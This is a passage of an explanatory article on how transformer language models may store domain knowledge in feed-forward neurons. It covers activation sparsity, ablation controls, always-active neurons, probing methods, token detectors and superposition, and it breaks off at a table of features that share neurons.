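# How Language Models Store Specialised Knowledge: Evidence from Sparse Activation and Single Neurons

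## Neurons, feed-forward layers and what it means to store knowledge

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. After training on very large collections of text, it can answer questions about medicine, biology, law or programming, although nobody assigns these fields to particular parts of the network. This knowledge must be stored in the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training, because the model can answer without an outside source. But the weights for one field may not be close together, and it may not be possible to identify them. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks produce their outputs, have investigated this mainly by studying neurons. They record which neurons respond to medical text or computer code, switch some of them off, and measure what abilities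 the model loses.

### The path of a token through the model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer and a feed-forward layer. Both layers compute something from the vector and add the result back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Researchers usually say that layers "read from" the stream and "write to" it, meaning that they multiply the vector by weights and add the product back. The vector at each token position has a few hundred numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. After the last block, the model multiplies the vector by a final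 matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

Attention moves information from the residual stream at one token to the stream at another. How much it moves from each token depends on how well the vectors at the two positions match.

The feed-forward layer, also called the MLP, works on each position separately. In the classic design, feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters, as Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) note in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. That is one reason to look for knowledge there.

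### The layer's formula and the neuron's activation

The older form of the layer has two weight matrices:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \max(0,\; xW_{\text{in}})\,W_{\text{out}}$$

Here $x$ is the residual-stream vector at one position, after a rescaling step. Multiplying it by $W_{\text{in}}$ gives a vector with more entries, typically four times as many. The function $\max(0, \cdot)$, known as ReLU, replaces every negative entry with zero. Multiplying the result by $W_{\text{out}}$, the down projection, restores the original number of entries.

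Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried out layers with a third matrix. The variant that caught on is SwiGLU:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \big(\text{Swish}(xW_{\text{gate}}) \otimes xW_{\text{up}}\big)\,W_{\text{down}}$$

The gate and up projections each produce a long vector, and the layer multiplies the two entry by entry (the symbol $\otimes$). Swish is a smooth relative of ReLU: $\text{Swish}(z) = z\,\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With the same number of parameters, the change lowered the prediction error Shazeer measured from 1.677 to 1.636. He had no explanation for the gain and credited it to "divine benevolence". *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models with SwiGLU layers, and Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *Prox* that SwiGLU is still the most widely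 adopted gated form.

A neuron is one coordinate of the long vector in the middle, and its activation is the value of that coordinate as it enters the down projection. In the older layer this is the number after ReLU. In a SwiGLU layer it is the product of the two branches, so that for neuron $i$, with gate weights $g_i$ and up weights $u_i$,

$$s_i = \text{Swish}(x \cdot g_i)\,(x \cdot u_i), \qquad \text{FFN}(x) = \sum_i s_i\, d_i$$

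where $d_i$ is the neuron's own row of the down projection. Each neuron contributes its output vector $d_i$, scaled by its activation, and the layer's output is the sum. Names for $s_i$ vary. Liu and colleagues speak of the intermediate state, while Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable But Not Detachable*, call it the pre-activation even though it comes after the nonlinearity. By their count Mistral-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, has 458,752 such neurons.

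The individual coordinates of a feed-forward layer's hidden vector are worth studying because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately, so the choice of axes affects the result. For example, ReLU turns the pair (3, −3) into (3, 0). If we first rotate the pair by 45 degrees, it becomes (4.24, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (3, −3) again. The residual stream is different. If we rotated it and every matrix that touches it to match, the model would behave exactly as before, so in theory no single coordinate of the stream means anything by itself. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls axes like those of the hidden vector a privileged basis and generally reserves the word "neuron" for them.

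This theory is a little too simple, because the coordinates of the residual stream are also special in practice. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* tentatively attributes this to Adam, the training algorithm, which rescales each coordinate separately. A privileged basis also doesn't guarantee that each neuron represents a single feature, since a model may represent more features than it has neurons by spreading them over shared neurons, which is called superposition. Still, it matters a good deal where the units are measured. When Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, searched Llama 3.1 8B for the units behind subject–verb agreement, they needed roughly a hundred times fewer units before the down projection than after it.

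### A layer with three neurons

This simplified example uses a residual stream of only three numbers. The first is high in medical text, the second in French text, and the third is the current score for "insulin" as the next token. (Real coordinates have no such labels.) An English sentence about a diabetic patient gives $x = (2, 0, 1)$. The example omits the rescaling step, and three ReLU neurons process $x$ as follows.

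| Neuron | Input weights | Activation | Output weights | Added to the stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | (0, 0, 2) | (0, 0, 4) |
| B | (2, 0, 0) | 4 | (0, 0, 0.1) | (0, 0, 0.4) |
| C | (−1, 1, 0) | 0 | (0, 0, −3) | (0, 0, 0) |

Neuron C detects French when the text is not medical or the French signal is strong. Its weighted sum here is −2, so ReLU sets its activation to zero. The layer adds 4.4 to the score for "insulin", raising it from 1 to 5.4. The score would be 1.4 without neuron A and 5.0 without neuron B. B responds to medical text twice as strongly as A, so ranking neurons by activation alone would put B first, but B adds only a tenth as much to the score because its output weights are small.

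Suppose neuron A now has a gate, with gate weights (1, 0, 0) and up weights (0.5, −1, 0). For the English sentence, the gate branch gives Swish(2) ≈ 1.76 and the up branch gives 1, so the activation is 1.76 and the score for "insulin" rises by about 3.5. In a French medical text with $x = (2, 3, 1)$, the gate branch is unchanged but the up branch gives −2. The activation is now −3.52, and the same neuron lowers the score for the English word by about 7. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) stress in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that a gated neuron can add its output vector in one context and subtract it in another. Studies that average the activation over a text therefore usually drop the sign first, which loses the direction of the neuron's effect.

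ReLU turned neuron C's −2 into exactly zero, but Swish turns it into −0.24. Activation sparsity means that only a small share of neurons contributes noticeably for a given token, so with Swish it depends on the threshold chosen for a noticeable contribution.

### The layer as a key-value memory

In the table, the input weights determine which pattern activates a neuron and the output weights determine the neuron's effect. Geva and colleagues built a theory of the whole layer on this division, calling a neuron's input weights its key and its output weights its value. Earlier researchers had built key-value memories into neural networks. Such a memory compares a query vector with every key and returns an average of the values, weighted by how well each key matched. The older feed-forward formula is the same except that the weights need not sum to one. According to *The Dual Form of Neural Networks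 Revisited* (2022), the researchers who introduced the transformer had already pointed out this resemblance. Geva and colleagues went on to ask what the keys and values of a trained model contain.

Their model had 16 layers of 4,096 neurons each and was trained on Wikipedia. They drew ten neurons at random from each layer, 160 in all, and for each one collected the 25 sentence beginnings from the training data that activated it most. Graduate students then looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average, and the patterns covered between 65 and 80 per cent of the examples. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were shallow, such as a shared last word. From layer 10 upward, shared topics were more common. One neuron in the top layer, for example, responded to text about television shows.

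For the values, the team multiplied each output vector by the model's final matrix to see which token scored highest, and compared that token with the word that followed the neuron's strongest example. The two almost never matched in the lower ten layers. Agreement rose to 3.5 per cent in the upper layers, far above the 0.0004 per cent expected from random guessing, but the two still differed for more than 96 per cent of neurons there.

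A feed-forward layer usually combines the values of many neurons, unlike a memory lookup in which one key matches and one value comes out. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 per cent of a layer's neurons, and in at least 68 per cent of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every single neuron in it. In 60 per cent of the remaining cases, the predicted token was a common word such as "the" or "of". Single neurons may store very frequent patterns, but for less frequent ones the layer's prediction comes from a sum over hundreds of neurons.

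The key-value description also applies to gated layers, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) uses it for Llama and Gemma models. In *Kformer*, Yao, Huang and colleagues (2022) took the description literally, converting textbook passages into extra key-value pairs and attaching them to the feed-forward layers of RoBERTa, an older language model. Accuracy on four-option medical exam questions rose from 27.4 to 30.0 per cent. Pasting the passages into the input gave 29.8 per cent, so adding them to the feed-forward layers was only slightly better. The experiment also concerns knowledge that the researchers put there themselves.

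The algebra behind the "memory" analogy holds for any layer of this shape, including an untrained one with random weights, so it is not evidence that a layer stores knowledge. That evidence has to come from experiments on trained models, which support several claims of very different strength.

### Readable, responsive, necessary, stored

Someone who says that a model stores medical knowledge in certain neurons may have found only that a text's subject can be predicted from those neurons' activations. The evidence may instead be that the neurons respond more to medical text than to other text, or that the model needs them to answer medical questions. The strongest claim is that the neurons' weights store the medical knowledge.

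Information is **readable** from a model's activations if a probe, a simple classifier trained on those activations, can predict it for new texts. Armstrong and colleagues could tell from activations which of four groups of school subjects a question belonged to, with over 85 per cent accuracy. Yet among 939,008 neurons in three models, they found none that owed more than 60 per cent of its activity, summed over the four groups, to a single group, so the information was spread across many neurons. Ye and colleagues ran probes on the feed-forward activations of Llama-3.1-8B and scored 0.876, but the score on a transformer with random weights was 0.837. Different words produce different vectors even in an untrained network, and a classifier can use those differences. A probe result therefore needs to be compared with an untrained baseline. Even a large margin over that baseline would show only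 that the model distinguishes medical questions, not that it can answer them.

To show that a neuron is **responsive** to a domain, researchers compare its average activation on that domain with its activation on others. However, a neuron that is more active on medicine than on poetry may be responding to Latin word endings or to the layout of exam questions. When Armstrong and colleagues fed in complete multiple-choice questions in a pilot, the activations at the last token grouped by the answer letter the model was about to give, and hardly at all by subject, so they removed the answer options. Even a neuron that does respond to medicine itself may not affect the model's output, as neuron B showed.

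**Necessary.** Ablation tests this by setting the activation of chosen neurons to zero, or to their average, and running the model again. Zero is simpler, but it can put the network into a state that no real text produces, which is why Arora and colleagues use the average in their main tests. Removing neurons at random does damage too, so the result needs a random control, the same ablation on an equal number of randomly chosen neurons. Armstrong and colleagues define the damage that neurons selected for domain $d'$ cause in domain $d$ as

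$$\Delta_{d' \to d} = \text{NLL}_d(\text{selected neurons off}) - \text{NLL}_d(\text{random neurons off})$$

where NLL, the negative log-likelihood, is lower the better the model predicts the text. A necessary and specialised set shows a large value for its own domain and values near zero for all the others. Without that second comparison a researcher could mistake general-purpose neurons for specialists. The team sets aside in advance the 0.1 per cent of neurons with the highest average activity, because removing them harms every domain.

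Their results on school mathematics show how much the random control can matter. Llama-3.2-3B solved 37.3 per cent of a set of word problems intact and 5.3 per cent without its code neurons. Ablating random neurons instead lowered the score to 29.3, which leaves 24 of the 32 points lost attributable to the code neurons. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, random ablation raised the score from 30.7 to 36.0, which the team attributes to sampling error. Several random draws would make a more reliable control than one. A stricter control would also match the random neurons to the code neurons by activity, since silencing barely active neurons has little effect.

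The 24-point difference shows that Llama needs those neurons for mathematics, but not that they store mathematical knowledge. They could instead hold some skill with symbols that code and mathematics share, or pass along results from elsewhere. Neuron A is ambiguous in the same way. Suppose an earlier layer had already identified the drug and recorded it in a fourth coordinate, and neuron A only converted that coordinate into a score for the word. Ablating A would still cut the score from 5.4 to 1.4, even though the medical knowledge was stored several layers earlier. Ablation can also miss stored knowledge. If two neurons hold the same association and either is sufficient, removing either one alone changes nothing, and a researcher relying only on ablation would conclude that neither stores it.

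Evidence that a neuron stores knowledge has to concern its weights. Researchers can change the neuron's output weights and check whether one association changes while related ones stay intact. They can also test whether the answer is already present in the residual stream before the neuron's layer, in which case the neuron only passes it on. Finally, they can delete the weights and briefly retrain the model on text that does not contain the lost facts. If the facts return, most of that knowledge was still stored elsewhere in the model.

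Even this evidence would support only a claim about how much medical knowledge depends on particular neurons. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* shows that any linear layer trained by the standard method, gradient descent, can be rewritten as a function of its training examples. This applies to the matrices in both attention and feed-forward layers. Medical text in the training data affects all of them, so saying that a set of neurons stores medical knowledge has to mean that far more of that knowledge depends on their weights than on the same number of weights elsewhere.

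## How few neurons are active for each token

If the same neurons were active on every token, researchers could not tell medical text from legal text by looking at which neurons fire. Searching for neurons specific to a domain therefore depends on how many neurons are active at once and whether the active ones change from token to token. Active neurons are easy to count in models with ReLU because an inactive neuron has a value of exactly zero.

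### The count in ReLU models

Li, You and colleagues (2023), in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, counted nonzero activations in T5-Base, a text model with 24 layers of 3,072 neurons each, and ViT-B16, an image model. On average, 3.0 per cent of activations were nonzero in T5, or about 92 neurons per layer, and 6.3 per cent were nonzero in ViT. Before training, the share was about 50 per cent, because random weights give positive and negative sums equally often. After training, 12.0 per cent of activations were nonzero in T5's densest layer and 1.1 per cent in its sparsest. The first and last few layers were denser than those in the middle.

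Larger models were sparser. In many middle layers of a 32-layer T5, fewer than 1 per cent of neurons were active, a level that no layer of the shallower versions reached. Widening the layers also lowered the percentage of active neurons, although it raised their number.

The team's control experiments count against reading sparsity as evidence that training has sorted the model's knowledge so that each input uses only the relevant part. When they trained image models on pictures with random labels, every layer still ended up with fewer than 10 per cent of its neurons active. Replacing the pictures with random pixels gave the same result. When they used an endless supply of random images with random labels, so that the model could not memorise its training data, some middle layers rose to between 10 and 20 per cent, still far below the starting level. The team ran these controls only on image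 models, but if networks trained on noise become sparse, then sparsity in a language model is not evidence of organised knowledge.

Li and colleagues suggest that the training process itself causes sparsity, and they prove part of this for a simplified network that ends in a ReLU layer. Let $a_i$ be the activation of an active neuron, $v_i$ its output vector and $y$ the target. With the squared error $L = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \sum_j a_j v_j - y \rVert^2$, the average gradient at the start of training is

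$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_i}\right] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big\langle v_i,\ \textstyle\sum_j a_j v_j - y\big\rangle\Big] = a_i\,\mathbb{E}\lVert v_i\rVert^2 > 0$$

At the start of training, the output vectors are random, with an average of zero and no relation to one another or to the target, so every term in the gradient cancels on average except the neuron's own. That term is positive, so lowering the activation lowers the error. An active neuron with a random output vector adds noise, which training reduces. The proof covers only the start of training, because the output vectors soon come to depend on the targets. In T5, the share of active neurons fell early in training and then stayed roughly level.

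### Counting without zeros

The team had to replace ViT's usual activation function, GELU, with ReLU before they could count zero activations. Someone studying an existing Llama, Qwen or Gemma model can't make that change. The gated neurons in these models almost never reach exactly zero, so counting nonzero activations would classify nearly every neuron as active on every token.

Most of the values are very small, however. Liu and colleagues plotted the activations in Qwen3-8B and found a sharp peak around zero with long tails on both sides, close to a Laplace distribution. In an exact Laplace distribution, the largest 30 per cent of values by magnitude would account for 88 per cent of the sum of squares.

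The choice of threshold therefore matters a good deal. Suppose a layer has ten neurons whose activations have absolute values of 6, 3, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.05, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.01, which add up to 10.

| A neuron is active if | Active neurons | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| its value is not zero | 10 | 0% |
| its value is above 0.15 | 4 | 60% |
| it is among the largest values that make up 90% of the total | 2 | 80% |
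| it is among the largest values that make up 99% of the total | 6 | 40% |

In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) use the kind of rule in the last two rows and choose the percentage based on the model's performance. For each token, they keep the largest activations that make up a chosen share of the layer's total and set the rest to zero. They gradually lower the share and run the model on nine standard tests of knowledge, reading and everyday reasoning. The *critical sparsity* is the highest proportion of neurons they can set to zero while the model keeps at least 99 per cent of its original accuracy.

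| Model | Critical sparsity, base model | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B | 50.2% | 50.0% |
| Gemma3-27B | 74.1% | 84.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 44.4% | 45.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.9% | 62.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 71.2% | 59.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.0% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 65.7% | 68.8% |

Instruction tuning is further training that teaches a model to follow requests. Larger models again tend to be sparser, but not always. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen base model tolerates more sparsity than the 32-billion-parameter one. Even so, the tuned Gemma3-27B still needs about 3,400 of the 21,504 neurons in each layer, and the base Llama-3.1-8B needs about 6,900 of 14,336. Szatkowski and colleagues regard their numbers as lower bounds on sparsity, because they apply one simple rule to all layers and a rule fitted to each layer might remove more neurons.

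Liu and colleagues instead measured the loss by perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting the next token. When they dropped the 70 per cent of neurons with the smallest activations for each token, perplexity rose by less than 3 per cent in most of the models they tested.

A model's test scores can hold steady while its perplexity gets much worse. Prox, the method these researchers built, uses a small amount of computation to estimate which neurons will have large activations, then computes only those. When it skipped about 62 per cent of the neurons in Gemma-3-12B, the average test score barely moved, from 77.9 to 77.6, but perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 7.4 to 36.0. That rise shows that the skipped neurons mattered. A percentage of "active" neurons in a gated model therefore means little unless we know how quality was measured. It also cannot be compared with the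 3 per cent in T5, where any positive value counted as active, however small.

Tokens also differ in how many neurons they need. With one fixed threshold per layer, Prox skipped less than 64 per cent of a layer's neurons for a tenth of the tokens and more than 81 per cent for another tenth. When Liu and colleagues instead kept the same number of neurons for every token, the scores of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B fell in all eight comparisons, by 1.8 points on average.

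Critical sparsity also varies with the subject of the test. Szatkowski and colleagues also examined LLaDA-8B, which produces a whole passage at once and refines it in steps. Its critical sparsity was 51 per cent on WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, and 81 per cent on the programming test HumanEval. A cutoff that is harmless for code may therefore remove neurons needed for other kinds of text, which is a problem for any study that applies one threshold to several domains.

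The pattern of sparsity across layers differs between models. In T5 the middle layers were the sparsest, while in LLaDA on the programming test they were slightly less sparse than the layers at either end. In Gemma3 and Qwen2.5 the same rule gave similar sparsity throughout the middle layers, with exceptions mostly near the start. Mixture-of-experts models add another kind of sparsity by design, sending each token to only a few of their feed-forward blocks.

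### Active per token and active over a corpus

All these figures describe the share of neurons active on one token. To find specialised neurons, researchers also need to know how often each neuron is active over a whole collection of text. Let $A_{ti}$ be 1 if neuron $i$ is active on token $t$ and 0 otherwise, with $n$ neurons and $T$ tokens. The two quantities are

$$r_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} A_{ti}, \qquad f_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} A_{ti}$$

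where $r_t$ is the share of neurons active on token $t$ and $f_i$ is the share of tokens on which neuron $i$ is active. Averaging $r_t$ over all tokens gives the same number as averaging $f_i$ over all neurons, because both averages count the same ones in the same table. The average therefore cannot show whether a few neurons do all the firing or many neurons take turns.

Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons, and exactly 50 of them fire on each token. Suppose also that a corpus of 10,000 tokens is divided equally among 20 subjects, including medicine and law, so that each subject has 500 tokens.

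| Which 50 neurons fire | How often each neuron fires | Firings of one neuron on the medical tokens | Firings of the same neuron on the legal tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same 50 every time | 50 neurons always, 950 never | 500 (or 0) | 500 (or 0) |
| A separate 50 for each subject | 5% of tokens | 500 for a medical neuron | 0 for a medical neuron |
| A random 50 for each token | about 5% of tokens | about 25 | about 25 |

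Sparsity per token is 95 per cent in every row. If the same 50 neurons fire every time, no neuron can be specific to medicine, because each one is either on for all subjects or off for all of them. Those 50 might still fire more strongly on some subjects, but that would be unrelated to sparsity. For subjects to differ in which neurons fire, different tokens must activate different neurons. The random arrangement meets that condition but has no specialisation. Each neuron also fires as often as in the fully specialised arrangement, so researchers can tell the two apart only by splitting the corpus by subject.

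Real layers come close to both extremes. In *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, Wild and Anderson (2024) trained a six-layer model with 32,768 neurons per layer on web text. They counted the neurons that fired on a single token, at least once in a sequence of 512 tokens, and at least once in a batch of 8,192 tokens. For the neurons that fired at least once in a sequence, they also recorded how often the median neuron fired.

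| Layer | Active on one token | Active somewhere in a sequence | Active somewhere in a batch | Median neuron's share of the sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1% | 12.2% | 13.3% | 13.5% |
| 2 | 6.8% | 71.7% | 79.3% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 7.1% | 58.8% | 71.0% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 6.4% | 54.2% | 73.0% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 2.6% | 50.7% | 86.1% | 0.5% |
| 6 | 3.0% | 58.0% | 95.6% | 0.6% |

The first and last layers have similar numbers of neurons active on each token, but the last layer uses far more distinct neurons over a batch. In the first layer, about 1,340 neurons fire on each token and only 4,360 fire across the batch, compared with about 980 and 31,300 in the last layer. Of the neurons that fire in a sequence, the most active tenth fire on at least roughly 95 per cent of its tokens in the first layer and at least 7 per cent in the last.

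The later layers of this model therefore have far more room for specialised neurons than the first. Wild and Anderson did not separate the text by subject, so their results do not show whether those layers contain any such neurons. The pattern also depends on how they trained the model. When they used a learning rate (the size of each training step) one third as large, 37.4 per cent of first-layer neurons were active in a batch instead of 13.3 per cent.

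Li and colleagues found that every neuron in T5's first layer fired at least once over 409,600 tokens. About 93.5 per cent of the neurons fired on fewer than a tenth of the tokens, and a few fired on about half of them.

### Neurons that are active on everything

Large gated models also contain a few units that are strongly active whatever the text is about. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, call them keystone neurons and found them with four prompts: a general-knowledge question, a mathematics problem, a programming task and a word problem in Chinese. They averaged each unit's absolute activation over the model's response to each prompt and kept the units that ranked near the top of their part of the network for all four. They then switched off increasing shares of these units and tested the model. Their "neurons" include rows and columns of the attention matrices,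 so only some are feed-forward neurons.

In Llama-3.1-8B they found 30 such units out of 1,245,184, and in the instruction-tuned version they found 90. Switching off those 90 lowered the tuned model's accuracy on general knowledge from 71.3 per cent to zero, and its scores for mathematics, programming and multilingual problems also fell to zero. Switching off 90 random units left its accuracy on general knowledge at 70.6 per cent. When they repeated the search with other prompts of the same four kinds, the sets of units overlapped by 97 per cent on average for this model and by at least 74 per cent for the other models.

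Ji and colleagues describe the result as a complete collapse of capability, which is too strong for some of the models. The general-knowledge test has four options per question, so guessing would score about 25 per cent. A score of zero suggests that the model no longer gave answers in a form that could be scored. In Qwen3-8B all four scores also fell to zero, but perplexity on web text rose only from 15.7 to 19.5, compared with 17.2 after random ablation, so the model could still predict ordinary text fairly well. The model may need these units to produce any usable answer, even if they don't store the knowledge in it.

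Replacing the activations of the 90 units with their average over a response did not help either, and all four scores were still zero.

Extreme values can distort the count of active neurons even before any ablation. If the largest activation in the ten-neuron example were 600 instead of 6, it would make up more than 90 per cent of the total, and the 90 per cent rule would count only that neuron as active, although the other nine had not changed. Szatkowski and colleagues found unusually high sparsity in a few layers of Gemma3-27B when they applied their rule to the gate values. They attribute this to massive activations, a few values many times larger than all the others, but did not test that explanation. They also warn that thresholds set when such values are present may become unstable on unfamiliar kinds of text.

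Studies of specialisation have to exclude always-active neurons, because they can be mistaken for specialists. A researcher who picks the neurons most active on medical text will pick these first, and would pick them again for law or poetry. Ranking neurons by the difference in average activation between domains doesn't solve the problem. A neuron that averages 50 on medicine and 48 on law (a difference of 2) would rank above one that averages 1 on medicine and 0.1 on law (a difference of 0.9), even though the second responds ten times as strongly to medicine as to law.

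Ablation then seems to confirm the mistake. If a set of 1,000 supposed medical units in the tuned Llama-3.1-8B happened to include the 90 keystone units, removing the set would reduce the model's medical score to zero. A random control would not reveal the error, because 1,000 units drawn at random would include on average only 0.07 of the 90. Only testing the model on other subjects would reveal it.

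Always-active neurons can also hide specialisation. If 50 neurons are active on medical text, 30 of them might be active on all text. The medical set would then share at least 60 per cent of its members with the set for any other subject, even if the other 20 neurons responded only to medical text.

The usual remedy is to remove the most active neurons before the search begins, as Armstrong and colleagues did with the top 0.1 per cent. No single cutoff suits every model. The keystone sets that Ji and colleagues found ranged from 0.002 per cent of all units in one model to 0.24 per cent in another, though their count includes attention. Researchers must also rank neurons by activity across all the domains they are comparing, because removing those most active on medical text alone could discard the specialised neurons they are looking for.

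## What single neurons respond to

Researchers set aside the always-active neurons and study what the others respond to. They read the texts that activate a neuron most, check which tokens its output weights promote, or test how well its activation predicts a label such as "French". Any of these methods can mislead, so careful studies combine them.

### How researchers read a neuron

The texts that activate a neuron most strongly are easy to collect, and Geva and colleagues based their descriptions on 25 of them per neuron. But these texts leave out whatever activates the neuron less strongly, and they depend on which collection is searched. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from the smallest model of the Pythia family, which the research group EleutherAI trained on a public text collection called the Pile. One neuron in the second layer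 responded to the phrase "prime factors", but also to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. In a search of 10 billion tokens, 16 of the 20 examples that activated it most strongly were German words beginning with "Schönhe". Someone who read only those 20 would conclude that the neuron detects one German word fragment.

Averaging a neuron's activation separately for every token in the vocabulary shows more of what the neuron responds to. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that each seemed to respond to the names of athletes in one sport, but the averages showed that most of these neurons responded to anything connected with their sport. The neuron that had seemed specific to hockey players seemed to respond to Canada instead.

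Researchers study a neuron's output with the model's final matrix, as Geva and colleagues did, but look at the neuron's direct effect on the score of every token, not only the highest scores. Gurnee and colleagues did this for neurons that are active on punctuation at the end of a sentence. These neurons raise the scores of most capitalised tokens, especially words like "Finally" and "However", and lower the scores of most lower-case ones. The lower-case tokens they raise most include "amazon" and "wordpress", so they probably also help the model write web addresses, where a lower-case letter follows a full stop. The calculation leaves out how later layers change the effect of the output vector, so it is most reliable near the end of the model.

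A probe that can use every neuron in a layer shows that the layer carries some information, but not which neurons carry it. In *sparse probing*, Gurnee and colleagues allow the probe only $k$ neurons. With $k = 1$, the search returns the single neuron whose activation best predicts the label. They score the result by F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of flagged passages that really have the label) with recall $R$ (the share of passages with the label that the probe flags):

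$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose 100 of 1,000 passages are French, and a neuron activates on 110 passages, 90 of them French. Its precision is 0.82, its recall is 0.90 and its F1 is 0.86. In a collection of 100,000 passages with only 1,000 in French, a neuron with the same error rates would activate on 900 French passages and 2,200 others, so its precision would fall to 0.29 and its F1 to 0.44. The team ran into this problem with a neuron that scored above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers. In the raw counts, titles accounted for less than half of its activations, and the rest came from section headings.

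The choice of counterexamples also affects what a neuron appears to respond to. If the test set contains only politicians and random words, a neuron that responds to people in general will look like a neuron for politicians. A neuron that responds to anything political will look like one too if the counterexamples are all people outside politics.

A label that needs several neurons is harder to interpret. Three neurons might jointly represent "athlete", or each might respond to a different sport. Researchers can tell these cases apart by checking whether the neurons fire together. That check doesn't work for a label like "living female footballer", because separate neurons for being alive, being female and football would also fire together, even though none represents the whole description.

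### Silent neurons, word detectors and positions

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, recorded only whether each neuron was on or off in OPT, a family of ReLU models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They ran more than 20 million tokens of encyclopedia articles, code, court opinions, medical abstracts and other text through the models. In some layers of the largest model, over 70 per cent of neurons never fired on any of this text. These "dead" neurons were all in the first half of the network.

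Some of the neurons that look dead may respond to patterns too rare to appear in the sample, such as mentions of an obscure disease. OPT was trained on 180 billion tokens, about 9,000 times as many as the sample contained.

Many of the living neurons in the first half detect particular words. Voita and colleagues counted a neuron as a *token detector* if at most five tokens accounted for at least 95 per cent of its activations and each of those tokens activated the neuron at least 95 per cent of the times the token appeared. The tokens were usually variants of one word, such as "school", "School" and "schools". The largest model had 5,351 token detectors in total, which is less than a sixth of the number of neurons in one of its layers. Each layer detected at most about 1,500 tokens, but different layers detected different tokens, and together they detected more than 10,000.

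More than 80 per cent of these token detectors have output vectors that point away from the tokens that activate them. The detector for "school", for example, lowers the scores of "school" and its variants and raises the scores of "girl", "boy" and "district", which might come next. Voita and colleagues conclude that the model removes the current word from the residual stream while it predicts the next one. A neuron that responds strongly to a medical term may therefore be removing that term from the residual stream.

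Other neurons respond to a token's position in the text and hardly at all to its content. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten neurons each fire only within certain ranges of positions and together cover every position. The team points out that such neurons don't fit the key-value theory, in which every key matches a pattern in the text.

Token position can also distort a comparison between domains. Suppose the medical texts are abstracts of 200 tokens, the legal texts are judgments of 2,000 tokens, and a neuron fires on the first 100 tokens of any text. It is active on half of the medical tokens and 5 per cent of the legal ones, so it looks ten times as responsive to medicine as to law.

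These findings may not carry over to current models. The 350-million-parameter OPT model had no dead neurons, which Voita and colleagues attribute to a difference in where it rescales its vectors. In gated models, the test for whether a neuron is on or off would also need a threshold.

### Neurons for a language or a type of text

Token detectors respond to particular tokens regardless of context. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to the kind of text a word appears in. They probed for more than 100 features in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. When probing for a language or text type, they averaged each neuron's activation over a whole passage before training the probe.

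Some single neurons in the middle layers were active almost only on French text, code in the programming language Go, or documents from the US patent office. Many programming languages use the word "return", but the Go neuron responded to it only in Go code. Switching off one French neuron raised the average prediction error on French text by 8 per cent in the smallest model and by 0.2 per cent in the largest.

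The labels fit these neurons only approximately. The French neuron also fires on French names in other languages, and many code neurons stop firing inside comments, which are notes in ordinary language. Gurnee and colleagues believe these neurons are monosemantic, meaning that each responds to a single feature, but they say this is extremely hard to prove. If the French neuron also responded to something that occurs once in a hundred million tokens, a random sample would probably miss it.

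Larger models on average used fewer neurons to represent a feature, though not for every feature. Some facts about people matched a single neuron well only once models were large enough. Some neurons also seemed to split as models grew. A small model might use one neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, Python constants and all-caps shouting online. A search for "words in capitals" would then find no single neuron that covers them all, even though the larger model makes finer distinctions.

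### Why unrelated features share neurons

The neuron that responds to "prime factors" and to German word fragments is polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated things. Such neurons result from superposition. The next table shows six features that share four neurons.

| Feature in the text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Patent claims | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
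| Norse myths | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Football scores | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Go code | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| French recipes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

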